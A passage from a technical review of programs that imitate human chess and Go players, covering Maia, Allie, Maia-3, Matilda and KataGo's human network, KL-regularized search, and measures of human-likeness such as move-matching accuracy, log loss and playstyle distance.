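Each Maia network was best at predicting players near its own rating band. The 1100 network was most accurate on players rated 1200, predicting 50.8 per cent of their moves, and the 1900 network was most accurate on players rated 1900, at 52.9 per cent. No version of Stockfish or Leela showed this pattern, and Maia's lowest score, 46 per cent, equalled either engine's best on any group. Maia also predicted people's large mistakes better than Leela did.

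The nine networks were still very similar. Even the 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65 per cent of positions, which suggests that players rated 800 points apart usually favour the same move.

### From Maia to Maia-3

Maia-2 (2024) replaced the nine networks with one. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The network receives the position and the rating bands of both players. It represents each band by an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training, which changes how the rest of the network processes the position. The network can therefore apply what it learns about chess from one band to all the others.

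Allie, the program from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treats a game as a text in which each of the 1,968 possible moves is a "word", and it predicts the next word from all the earlier ones. Its developers started from GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it on 91 million blitz games. Allie also predicts how long a person would think and who will win, and it treats resignation as one more possible move. Its predicted thinking times correlated with people's real ones at 0.70. It resigned in 86 per cent of positions where the person resigned, and in 0.1 per cent of the others. At that second rate, Allie would resign early in about one in 25 games of 40 turns, although it resigns only when it rates its position as nearly lost.

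Maia-3 (May 2026) again takes the board position as its input. Its network processes the 64 squares separately and passes information between them. It learns which squares to connect in which positions, for example linking a rook's square to the squares the rook could reach. *Chessformer*, which introduced Maia-3, argues that earlier designs fitted the geometry of chess poorly. Maia-3 learned from Lichess blitz games played between January 2023 and July 2025, sampled so that all skill levels counted equally.

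The table gives results on 884,049 positions from 2022 Lichess blitz games. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, so their count indicates its size.

| Program | Same move as the person | Parameters | Receives earlier moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million in all | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | Yes |
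| Maia-3, smallest version | 55.4% | 5 million | Yes |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million | Yes |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million | Yes |
| Maia-3, middle version | 56.6% | 23 million | Yes |
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% | 79 million | Yes |

GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model from OpenAI, received each game as written notation. As far as Allie's developers know, OpenAI never specifically trained it to play chess, but its training data probably included many game records.

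The test puts Maia at a slight disadvantage, but Maia-3's lead is much too large to be explained by that. The test includes roughly equal numbers of games from all skill levels, while Maia learned only from players rated 1100 to 1999. On players in that range, Maia matched nearly 53 per cent of moves at best.

Smaller differences are less certain. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) ran several of these programs on the same benchmark and got 50.4 per cent for Maia, 52.3 for Maia-2, 55.0 for GPT-3.5 and 56.4 for Allie without search. The order is the same as before, but GPT-3.5 scored 1.3 points higher, slightly more than the gap between Allie with search and Maia-3. The test setup can therefore affect a score as much as a new program does. Siu and Istead's own program, which takes written instructions about a player's strength or opening, scored 55.5 per cent.

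None of these programs is likely to predict human moves with close to 100 per cent accuracy. Tang and colleagues point out that even a single player won't always choose the same move in the same position. If 40 per cent of players choose one move, 35 per cent another and 25 per cent a third, the best possible guess is right 40 per cent of the time.

### What ratings and earlier moves add

A program needs the player's rating because weak and strong players choose different moves. When the 1900 network predicted the moves of players rated 1100, it matched 46 per cent of them, about five points below the 1100 network's peak accuracy. Those two bands are the furthest apart of the nine, and a network only one band away from the player's rating does nearly as well as the matching network.

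Maia and Maia-2 group players into rating bands, so they treat players rated 1500 and 1599 as identical but put a player rated 1499 in a different group. Allie instead learns one embedding for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and takes a weighted average of the two. For a player rated k, the weight on the 500 embedding is (3000 − k)/2500, so a 1500-rated player gets 60 per cent of the weak embedding and 40 per cent of the strong one. Players with nearly equal ratings therefore get nearly equal inputs, and the model needs fewer games at each rating. Maia-3 uses the same method on a scale from 0 to 5000.

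The value of earlier moves for predicting the next one is more surprising, because the best move in chess depends only on the current position and a few facts about the past, such as whether the king has moved. But people carry out plans over several turns, and they tend to focus on where the opponent has just moved. If a player brought a knight halfway to a good square last turn, they are more likely to move it the rest of the way than the position alone would suggest.

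McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that giving Maia the last twelve moves, six by each side, raised its accuracy by about three percentage points, although *Chessformer* lists Maia as having no history in the common test. Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when it received the previous seven positions, but increasing this to 31 brought no significant further gain. This suggests that positions from more than a few moves ago add little to what the current board shows about a person's next move.

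Human-likeness depends more on a network's training data than on its design. Maia-3 can imitate a club player, and its developers used the same design in a network trained on Leela's self-play games. That network added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength, and Leela then won several tournaments ahead of Stockfish, the strongest engine in the world.

### Imitating one person

Maia and its successors predict what people of a certain strength tend to play. An earlier attempt to imitate individuals continued Maia's training on one person's games, but it needed about 5,000 games per person. With 1,000 games, the personal version was worse than ordinary Maia. Tang and colleagues estimate that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have played that many.

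Maia4All can learn to imitate a new player from 20 games. It first trains Maia-2 on very active players from every skill level, giving each player a separate embedding instead of one per rating band. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar of these players and averages their embeddings. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only this average.

The test used ten new players from each of eleven skill levels, with about 20 games from each player to learn from. Maia-2 matched 51.5 per cent of their moves. Training it directly on the 20 games raised this to 51.9 per cent. Preparing it on the active players first gave 52.5 per cent, and starting from similar players gave 53.2 per cent. The total gain is about one extra matched move in every 57, which is comparable to what the earlier method gained from 5,000 games.

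Some of the gain may come from estimating the player's strength better, not from capturing their style. When the researchers plotted the starting embeddings, the main pattern was a line from weaker to stronger players, with individual variation around it. If a player's rating is out of date, matching them with people of the right strength would help the program imitate them, even if their styles had nothing in common.

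### Imitating Go players of any rank or period

Go has a similar program. In July 2024, KataGo's developers released a network that predicts human moves and takes the player's rank as an input. Amateur Go ranks run from around 20 kyu or lower for beginners up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan.

KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* shows how the network's predictions change with rank. In its example position, the network predicts that a 20-kyu player will follow the opponent by placing a stone next to the last one played. It predicts that a 1-dan player will choose a move that shows some awareness of good local shape, and that a 9-dan player will hit a specific weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best moves on the board. The example is hand-picked and comes from a less-trained version of the network, so it doesn't show how accurate the predictions are.

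The network can also imitate professionals from a chosen year, as far back as 1800 according to *KataGo v1.15.x*. This is useful because professional play changed a lot after AlphaGo.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using a network that predicts human moves in teaching. Two mistakes may be equally damaging, but if even moderately stronger players would probably make the first one too, the second is more worth reviewing. An ordinary engine can measure how damaging each mistake is, but not how likely stronger players are to make it.

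### Why imitators are weaker than the best people

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how an imitator can play better or worse than the people it copies. The weakest Maia networks seem to play better than the people they learned from. Weak players make many mistakes, but not the same ones as each other, so the most popular move in a position is often sound. A program that always plays that move avoids many of the individual errors.

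At higher levels, programs that imitate human moves play worse than the people they imitate. Maia's 1900 network plays hundreds of rating points below its human models, except in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate and rely on intuition. Go programs that learned only from top players' games have reached no more than a middling expert level on public servers.

The main reason is probably that strong players check their ideas before they move. Suppose that capturing a pawn looks natural but loses a rook three moves later. A grandmaster considers the capture, finds the refutation and plays something else. An imitation network uses only the general appearance of the position, and might give the capture a probability of 10 per cent. If five such positions come up in a game and the network chooses moves according to its probabilities, it has a 41 per cent chance of making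 at least one of these mistakes. It would then lose even though its moves could match the grandmaster's in nearly every other position.

Always playing the most probable human move makes a program stronger, but not strong enough to match top players. Allie played this way with its rating input set to 2500 and still lost 75 per cent of its games against players rated above 2400. KataGo's developers describe the same limit in their network that predicts human moves, comparing its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (reading is the Go term for calculating ahead).

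### How search can stay close to human choices

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding search to Maia, the obvious remedy, lowered its accuracy at matching human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to search settings designed for a strong engine, which move the program too far from human choices. They wanted a search that would depart from those choices only when the gain was worthwhile.

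The idea is easiest to explain as a trade. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person plays move a, according to an imitation network, and let Q(a) be the move's value according to search, for example the chance of winning. The program picks its own probabilities π(a) to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)).

The first sum is the expected value of the program's choice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the program's probabilities equal the human ones and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for differing from people.

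At the best choice of π, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't bring any gain. This means that Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every move. Rearranging gives the rule

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ).

The program multiplies the probability that a human would play each move by a factor that rises with the move's value, then scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a position has three reasonable moves. People play A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, but search rates C far higher than A or B.

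| Move | Human probability | Value | New probability, λ = 1 | New probability, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.50 | 58% | 33% |
| B | 30% | 0.55 | 30% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 0.70 | 12% | 40% |

With λ = 1, the three products are 0.6 × e^0.5 = 0.989, 0.3 × e^0.55 = 0.520 and 0.1 × e^0.7 = 0.201. Dividing each by their sum, 1.711, gives 58, 30 and 12 per cent, so the program still plays almost exactly like a person. With λ = 0.1, the exponents are ten times as large, so the products are 89.0, 73.4 and 109.7, and C becomes the most likely move. The program's average value is then 0.594, compared with 0.535 for the human probabilities.

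If 60 per cent of people choose A, that gain makes the program less human-like. A program that picks its most probable move would match people 60 per cent of the time with λ = 1 and only 10 per cent with λ = 0.1. But the human probabilities are a network's estimates. If the players are experts who calculate, many of them may find C, and the network's estimate for C would be too low because the network can't calculate. In that case, search makes the program both stronger and more human-like.

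### What the search did in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in chess and Go with Monte Carlo tree search, the method KataGo uses. On each pass, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1),

where N is the number of passes so far through the position and n(a) is how many of them followed move a. The constant c does roughly the job of λ. When it is large, the search spends most of its passes on moves that people are likely to play, and when it is small, it quickly concentrates on whatever has the best value. The mathematics differs slightly from the rule above, but the researchers found that the exact form made little difference.

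Researchers added a search with 50 passes per move to three of Maia's networks and to a Go network trained on professional games, then measured how often the resulting programs matched people's moves.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
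| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

In every row, accuracy rises with a little search and then falls as c gets smaller. Accuracy barely improves for players rated 1100, and the best setting for them stays closest to the original network. For players rated 1900, it improves by about a point, and a freer search works best. This fits the idea that stronger players calculate more and care more about small differences in value.

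The search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90 per cent of games against the same network without search and still predicted human moves better than it did. Both sides chose moves at random according to their probabilities, so the version without search would have made many avoidable blunders. The figure therefore probably overstates how much search would help a program that always plays its most probable move. The researchers did not test the programs against people.

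They used the exponential rule itself in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and must both cooperate and compete. In the version without messages, a program with λ = 0.1 predicted people's moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than a search with no tie to human play and also predicted people's moves better. Two programs trained through self-play matched only 29 and 38 per cent of human moves.

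In Diplomacy, making the program play slightly more like humans made it stronger. This is plausible in a game with seven players, because a program that plays by unfamiliar conventions may fail to get the cooperation it needs. Chess and Go have only two players with opposite interests, so an engine that already evaluates moves far better than people has less to gain from imitating them.

### Allie's games against people

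Allie's developers also made its search imitate how people divide their thinking time. Most engines do about the same amount of work on every move, but people play an obvious recapture at once and stop to think at critical moments. Allie predicts how many seconds a person would spend on the position and makes its number of search passes proportional to that time. The developers set the proportion so that the average was 50 passes.

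The developers then put Allie and Maia on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against five versions of the programs. For each group of players, they calculated a program's Elo rating from its results and compared it with the players' average rating. A program that adapted perfectly to its opponents' strength would score half the points in every group, so the difference between the two ratings would be zero.

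| Program | Average difference | Largest difference | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, no search, always the most probable move for a 2500-rated player | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, same search on every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
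| Allie, search proportional to thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie played more than 350 rating points below its strongest group of opponents. When it searched in proportion to thinking time, it was about as strong as they were, although it had learned only from human games. It also performed 210 rating points better than a version that searched equally on every move and used the same total computation. Both versions with search matched 55.9 per cent of people's moves, 0.2 percentage points more than Allie without search. Search therefore made Allie stronger without reducing its overall accuracy, and it improved predictions for players rated about 2300 or higher.

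The close agreement at 2500 is probably partly luck. If the games had been spread evenly over the versions and rating groups, each result would be based on about 190 games, enough to estimate a rating to within roughly 50 points. There may well have been fewer games against the strongest players, who are rare. An advantage of 210 points is harder to attribute to chance. However, Marcus later found that Allie plays at a different strength from the one it is set to, so the calibration may not hold under other conditions.

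Many people liked playing against Allie, and one contrasted its "human mistakes" with the absurd mistakes of weakened Stockfish. A common complaint was that Allie blundered late in the game, even though it predicted people's moves more accurately towards the end of games. Both can be true because many late moves are easy to predict, and a single endgame blunder often decides the result.

### Matilda and the strongest players

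Allie's search relies on its own estimate of who is winning, which it learned from human games. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) instead gives an imitation program the evaluations of a superhuman engine. Maia-3 first proposes the 16 moves that a person is most likely to play. Stockfish evaluates each of them, and a small third network combines the evaluations with Maia-3's probabilities to predict the person's move. This network learns from human games how closely strong players' moves agree with Stockfish's evaluations and when they differ, so it doesn't simply favour Stockfish's choice.

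Before training, Matilda's predictions are identical to Maia-3's, so any later difference comes from what the third network has learned. In blitz games by players rated above 3000 on Lichess, Matilda raised move-matching accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent, a much larger gain than Jacob and colleagues found for weaker players.

Carlson also measured the gain with a score based on the probability the program gave to the person's actual move. For blitz and slightly slower games combined, the score improved by about half a per cent for players rated 2500 to 2800, 4 per cent for those rated 2800 to 2900, 12 per cent for 2900 to 3000 and 22 per cent above 3000. A version trained on the same games without Stockfish's evaluations improved by only about half a per cent at any of the highest levels. The gain therefore comes from Stockfish's evaluations and not from the extra training games.

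Stockfish's evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the person avoided it. Pure imitation should fail in these positions if strong players do check their moves before playing them.

Another explanation is that top players have memorised engine moves, or that some were secretly using an engine. Official bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made up between 76 and 98 per cent of the data rated above 3000 before Carlson removed them. Only 105 human players remained in that group, and some of them may have been undetected cheats.

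The best evidence against this explanation comes from Go, where Carlson repeated the experiment with KataGo and its human network. Search evaluations made almost no difference for amateurs but improved predictions of professionals by 1.8 per cent in games from 2014 and 2015, and by 2.2 per cent in games from 2025. Most of the 2014 and 2015 games were played before any program could beat a top professional, so those players can't have been copying superhuman moves. The difference between the two gains is also not statistically significant. Professionals seem to have found the moves that search helped predict by calculating.

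Matilda shows that a superhuman engine can help to imitate people, as long as another part of the program determines when people would agree with the engine. But all these results come from predicting recorded moves, so they don't establish how strong Matilda would be in a game or whether its opponents would find its play human-like.

### Human-like play beyond human strength

Human-likeness has a clear meaning for a program as strong as a grandmaster, because researchers can compare its moves with those of grandmasters. They have no such comparison for a program stronger than the best human players. Maia-3's rating input could be set to 4000, since its scale runs to 5000, but no person with such a rating appears in its training games. Carlson found its ratings unreliable from about 2600 upwards. Siu and Istead saw a similar failure at the low end, where their program's moves became stronger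 again when they asked it to play far below the weakest players in its training data.

One possible meaning is that the program plays only moves that people might play. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes* describes a setting that aims for this by combining the 9-dan human network with search. The developers call the result "possibly mildly-superhuman" and say it keeps a noticeable human bias, but they give no measurements of its strength or its human bias.

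A program tied to human play by the exponential rule would almost never play a move like AlphaGo's move 37, which Google said had a human probability of 1 in 10,000. To become as probable as a move that people play 60 per cent of the time, such a move would need a chance of winning 87 percentage points higher with λ = 0.1, or almost 9 points higher with λ = 0.01. Few moves that surprise professionals improve the chance of winning by even the smaller amount.

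A program that plays only moves people would consider could still be superhuman. Even for players rated above 3000, the move played is among Maia-3's 16 most likely moves 99.7 per cent of the time. An engine that always played the best of those 16 would probably beat any human, because the strongest move is usually one that some people would consider. Each of its moves could pass for a person's, but no person chooses so well every time, so whether it counts as human-like depends on whether one looks at single moves or whole games.

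Another possible meaning is that the program plays as people would if they kept improving in the way they have so far. Jacob and colleagues found some support for this. When they added search to a Maia network, its predictions improved most for players rated higher than those it had learned from. So part of the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 1900-rated one resembles a little extra search, and a program could keep adding search until it played better than the best humans.

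But people don't always improve in the same direction. Go professionals had hardly improved for decades before 2016, and then changed their openings after studying AlphaGo. Researchers could use KataGo's human network to test whether search could have predicted that change. They could set the network to imitate professionals of 2015, add search until it was as strong as professionals of 2021, and count how often it chose the moves the later players made. If it matched those moves no more often than the 2015 network alone, there would be little reason to trust the same method beyond human strength.

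## What do statistical measures of human-likeness capture?

Most statistical measures of human-likeness capture how well a program predicts single moves in recorded games. On the most common one, move-matching accuracy, a program that always plays the most popular move can score higher than one that varies its moves exactly as people do. Other measures correct this flaw, but some need more data than game records contain, and very few of them test whether a program follows a plan.

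### Why a perfect copy loses

Suppose that people who reach a certain position play move A 60 per cent of the time and move B 40 per cent. Let p(a) be the probability that a person plays move a, and q(a) the probability that the program does. If the program picks its moves at random according to q, it should match people at a rate of

M = Σ p(a) q(a),

and its score for a whole test is the average of M over all positions. A program that always plays A scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 per cent. A perfect copy of the human mixture scores only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent. Rautureau points out that a policy doesn't even score 100 per cent against itself, and that the measure always favours programs that commit to one move.

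Two people from this population would also choose the same move 52 per cent of the time. A program can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Similarly, two bots in the 2012 BotPrize received more "human" verdicts than the human players did.

Chess researchers usually score only the program's most probable move, so a program is not penalised for varying its moves as people do. But this measure cannot distinguish between programs that rank the same move first. If people play move A 60 per cent of the time in a position, a program that reproduces their move frequencies exactly scores 60 per cent, and so do a program that always plays A and one that gives A a probability of 51 per cent.

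Siu and Istead report both versions. They call M "expected accuracy", the average probability that a program gives to the move the person played. The two measures can rank programs differently. In a test on rapid games, Allie's most probable move matched the person's 56.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.9 per cent for one variant of Siu and Istead's program. But that variant had the higher expected accuracy, 44.3 per cent compared with Allie's 43.5 per cent.

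A program's expected accuracy can rise while its probabilities become less realistic. If people play move A 60 per cent of the time and move B 40 per cent, a program that matches those probabilities has an expected accuracy of 52 per cent. Raising its probability of A to 100 per cent increases its expected accuracy to 60 per cent. A gain in expected accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily show better calibration, as Siu and Istead suggest it does.

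### Log loss and perplexity

Log loss ranks the two programs correctly. For each recorded move, it takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to that move, then averages the results. Its expected value in one position is

L = −Σ p(a) ln q(a).

The perfect copy has a log loss of −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673, where lower is better. A program that plays A 90 per cent of the time has a log loss of 0.984. The program that always plays A has an infinite log loss, because it gives B a probability of zero and people sometimes play B.

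A program's expected log loss in predicting people's actions equals the entropy of those actions, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), plus the KL divergence of the program's probabilities from people's, where p(a) is the probability that people choose action a. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal, so no program can have a lower expected log loss than one that matches people's probabilities exactly.

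Perplexity is e^L, so it ranks programs in the same order as L but on a scale that is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 2 means that the program predicts people's moves as well as an even guess between two moves would. The perfect copy's perplexity is 1.96, and the 90/10 program's is 2.68, which is worse than an even guess.

Log loss works badly for an engine such as Stockfish, which normally returns one move without probabilities. Researchers can give every other move a small minimum probability, but the result then depends on the minimum. The program that always plays A has a log loss of 1.85 if B gets 1 per cent and 2.76 if B gets 0.1 per cent.

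A looser measure allows for variety by counting a match if the person's move is among the program's top few. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used the top three for this reason. *StudentSim* (2026), which tests language models that simulate individual learners, argues that this rewards a program for hedging. In the two-move position, every program would score 100 per cent on its top two. Top-three accuracy is more informative alongside a measure based on probabilities. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), for example, reports it with the log probability of people's moves.

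### Distances between people's choices and a program's

Another approach is to estimate how often people play each move and measure how far the program's probabilities are from theirs. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

If a coin toss decides whether an observer sees a move by a person or by the program, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is the average information, in bits, that the move gives about who played it. For the program that always plays A, this is 0.236 bits out of a possible 1. The observer can be sure who played only after seeing B, which the program never plays. Researchers often take the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.486 here.

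The Hellinger distance depends on how much the two sets of probabilities overlap:

H = √(1 − Σ √(p(a) q(a))).

For the program that always plays A, the overlap is √0.6 = 0.775 and the distance is 0.475. This measure is especially sensitive to moves that one side plays rarely and the other never plays. A change from 0 to 1 per cent affects it much more than a change from 50 to 51 per cent.

The table applies the measures to four programs in the same position. The last column shows playstyle distance, calculated here as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

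| How often the program plays A and B | Expected match | Log loss | Perplexity | Jensen-Shannon distance | Hellinger distance | Playstyle distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 52% | 0.673 | 1.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 2.00 | 0.085 | 0.071 | 0.141 |
| 90% and 10% | 58% | 0.984 | 2.68 | 0.302 | 0.255 | 0.424 |
| 100% and 0% | 60% | Infinite | Infinite | 0.486 | 0.475 | 0.566 |

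Every measure except expected match ranks the programs correctly. But researchers can calculate the distances only if they know that people play A 60 per cent of the time. *StudentSim* argues that game records rarely show such frequencies for an individual, because they usually contain only one move per position.

If researchers calculate the distances anyway, a program that always plays A can again score as closer to the person than a perfect copy does. With a single recorded visit, the person appears to play either A or B all the time. The perfect copy's Hellinger distance is then 0.475 if the record shows A and 0.606 if it shows B, or 0.527 on average. The program that always plays A gets a distance of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an average of 0.4.

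Log loss avoids this problem because it needs only the program's probability for the recorded move. Over enough different positions, the perfect copy still has the lowest average loss. Log loss is therefore the better choice for most chess data, if the program gives probabilities.

### Comparing styles across many positions

Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, designed playstyle distance to compare two sets of recordings without defining any styles in advance. It finds the situations that occur in both sets, measures how differently the two players act in each, and averages the results:

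d(X, Y) = ½ Σ (w_X(s) + w_Y(s)) · ‖p_X(s) − p_Y(s)‖.

Here s is a shared situation, p_X(s) is the list of player X's probabilities for each action in s, and w_X(s) is the fraction of X's visits to shared situations that are to s. Exact screens seldom recur in video games, so a neural network first groups similar screens, and each group counts as one situation.

In one test, six people drove in a racing game, each using a speed booster in their own way. Playstyle distance matched new recordings to the right driver 93 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. When the researchers replaced the straight-line distance with KL divergence, accuracy fell to 37 per cent, probably because KL divergence becomes infinite when one recording contains an action that never appears in the other.

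Playstyle distance compares two players only in situations that both reach. If a program opened every game with moves that a person never plays, but behaved exactly like that person in the few positions they both reached, the distance between them would be zero.

*Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2024) defines a measure called playstyle similarity. For each situation that both players reached, the measure converts the distance d between their behaviour into a similarity, e^(−d), which is 1 when they behave identically. It then adds up these similarities and divides by the number of different situations that either player reached.

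In one version of the measure, the similarity in a position is the overlap used in the Hellinger distance, which is 1 for the perfect copy and 0.775 for the program that always plays A. Suppose a person reached the 60/40 position and one other, while each program reached the 60/40 position and one that the person did not reach. Each program then shares one position out of three with the person, so the scores fall to 0.333 and 0.258.

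The measure can detect individual habits, but it needs many games. Lin and colleagues used it to identify 200 Go players from the first ten moves of their games. Its accuracy was 3 per cent with one game to identify and one for comparison per player, and 97 per cent with 100 of each.

Counting unshared situations can also make a measure less accurate when chance determines which situations a player meets. The puzzle game 2048 adds tiles at random, so two games soon differ whatever the player's style. When Lin and colleagues tried to tell apart ten versions of a 2048 program, playstyle distance identified the correct version 98.9 per cent of the time and playstyle similarity only 71.3 per cent.

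### The average player may not exist

The 60/40 split could arise because everyone plays A 60 per cent of the time, or because 60 per cent of people always play A and the rest always play B. In both cases, a program that plays A 60 per cent of the time exactly matches the population's move frequencies and has a log loss of 0.673. But in the second case it doesn't play like any individual person. When the position comes up twice, every real player repeats their move, while the program does so only 52 per cent of the time.

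The same problem arises when language models are used in place of people. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) notes that a model can match a mixture of people without behaving like any person in it.

In a thesis, Rautureau looked for this effect in Lichess games from 2017, using nine rating groups of 9,743 to 32,419 players each. Rautureau measured how much a player's choices vary by dividing the entropy of the move probabilities by the highest entropy possible for that number of legal moves. A score of 0 means the player always makes the same move in a position, and 1 means all legal moves are equally likely. If A and B are the only legal moves, the 60/40 mixture scores 0.97.

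Rautureau found a "striking difference" between the average policy and individual ones, with the average policy less focused. The thesis plots the gap by rating group but doesn't summarize it in a single number.

Some of this gap would appear even if all players had the same policy, because people look more consistent than they are when they are observed only a few times. Rautureau kept only positions with more than three observations. If someone who plays A 60 per cent of the time visits the position four times, the calculation gives an average of about 0.75 instead of 0.97. People surely differ in their habits, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much.

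Positions that one player has reached several times after move 10 are also unusual. Most of them probably come from openings that the player repeats, where the player may rely more on habit than in the rest of the game.

### An outlier test that rejected real players

Rautureau then tried to avoid the average player altogether. The proposed test treats each real player as a point, with distances between players based on how differently they choose moves, and asks whether a program falls among them. It calculates how closely packed the players are around the program and compares this with how closely packed they are around its nearest neighbours:

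outlier score = average density around the neighbours / density around the program.

A score near 1 means the program plays much like the human players. A much higher score means it plays unlike any of them, even if it is close to their average. The score would therefore identify the program that mixes A and B when every real player sticks to one of them.

To set the threshold, Rautureau applied the test to the real players, aiming to flag at most 5 per cent of them. At best, it flagged about 58.67 per cent. A test that rejects most people can't show that a program is unlike people, so the thesis reports no result for the programs.

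Rautureau attributes the failure to the available distances, which don't behave like distances on a map. If Anna and Ben made the same choices in the only position they share, the distance between them is zero. Ben and Carla may also be at distance zero, based on a different shared position, even though Anna and Carla made opposite choices in a third. Ben is then in the same place as two people who are far apart, so "density" loses its meaning.

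A penalty for positions that two players don't share did not solve the problem, because the experiment assumed that a program had visited exactly the same positions as each person it was compared with. The penalty therefore never applied to programs, and they scored as more human-like than the people did.

### The unknown ceiling

Move-matching accuracy has a ceiling because people don't always play the same move in the same position. A score of 57 per cent would be close to that ceiling if players split 60/40 between two moves in every position, but far below it if they split 90/10.

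The ceiling also depends on what information the program has. If 60 per cent of people always play A and the rest always play B, a program that is not told who is playing can match at most 60 per cent of moves, but one that can identify the player can match them all. Information such as the player's identity, earlier moves or remaining time can therefore raise the ceiling as well as the score.

Researchers could estimate the highest possible accuracy in predicting human moves from positions that many similar players have faced. But most of those positions are in the opening, which chess tests usually leave out. For the middle of the game, nobody knows how much of the 43 per cent of moves that the program fails to predict is due to its errors and how much to variability among people.

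### Which people, and which positions

Like the Stockfish test, the usual chess test leaves out openings and every move after a player runs short of time. *Chessformer* justifies the time filter on the grounds that moves become noisier under pressure.

These filters change the score. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) tested the largest version of Maia-3 on Lichess games from May 2026 while relaxing the filters in steps.

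| Positions included | Number of positions | Maia-3's move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blitz games, with both filters | 515,927 | 57.46% |
| All positions from blitz games | 721,907 | 57.04% |
| All positions from games at every speed | 1,485,359 | 55.45% |

The same program scores two percentage points lower in the last row than in the first, a larger gap than the one between it and its closest rival on the standard test. Its developers trained it only on blitz games without time trouble, so the last row also shows how it performs under conditions that were not in its training data.

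A program's score also depends on the mix of players in the test. Siu and Istead found that their program's accuracy generally rose with the ratings of both players, so the same program would score better on a test with more strong players.

Excluding openings makes sense if the aim is to test judgement in unfamiliar positions, but less sense if it is to imitate a person, because openings reveal a lot about who is playing. Lin and colleagues identified Go players from only the first ten moves of each game.

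The case for excluding moves made in time trouble is weaker. Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical programs, one of which also received the time control, both players' remaining time and how quickly they had recently been moving. Even the program without this information matched 56.6 per cent of moves when players had under 5 per cent of their time left, compared with 54.2 per cent when they had over half. This shows that moves made under time pressure aren't too noisy to predict, but not that time pressure makes people more predictable, because the positions differ.

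Over all positions, the clock information raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but it made a larger difference to mistakes. Dziwniel and Lu used Stockfish to measure how much each move lost in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. People lost 60 centipawns per move on average with plenty of time and 136 when time had nearly run out. In those last moments, the program without clock information lost 15 fewer centipawns per move than people did, while the program with it was within about one centipawn of them.

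The researchers also compared blunder rates in the positions where people had the least time. People blundered in 11.6 per cent of these positions, the program with the clock in 11.4 per cent and the program without it in 9.5 per cent. When the researchers gave the program with the clock a false reading that showed plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0 per cent. The positions were the same, so this is strong evidence that the program was responding to the clock.

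However, average loss can't replace move matching. *StudentSim* argues that average loss measures how badly a program plays, not how closely it follows a particular person. Two players could each lose an average of 60 centipawns per move while making entirely different mistakes.

### Plans, timing and the opponent

A program whose individual moves are plausible may still switch plans as if a different person chose each one. Suppose that 60 per cent of people attack on two consecutive turns and 40 per cent defend on both. A program that matches these probabilities on each turn but chooses independently each time will change plan in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of games, although none of the people do.

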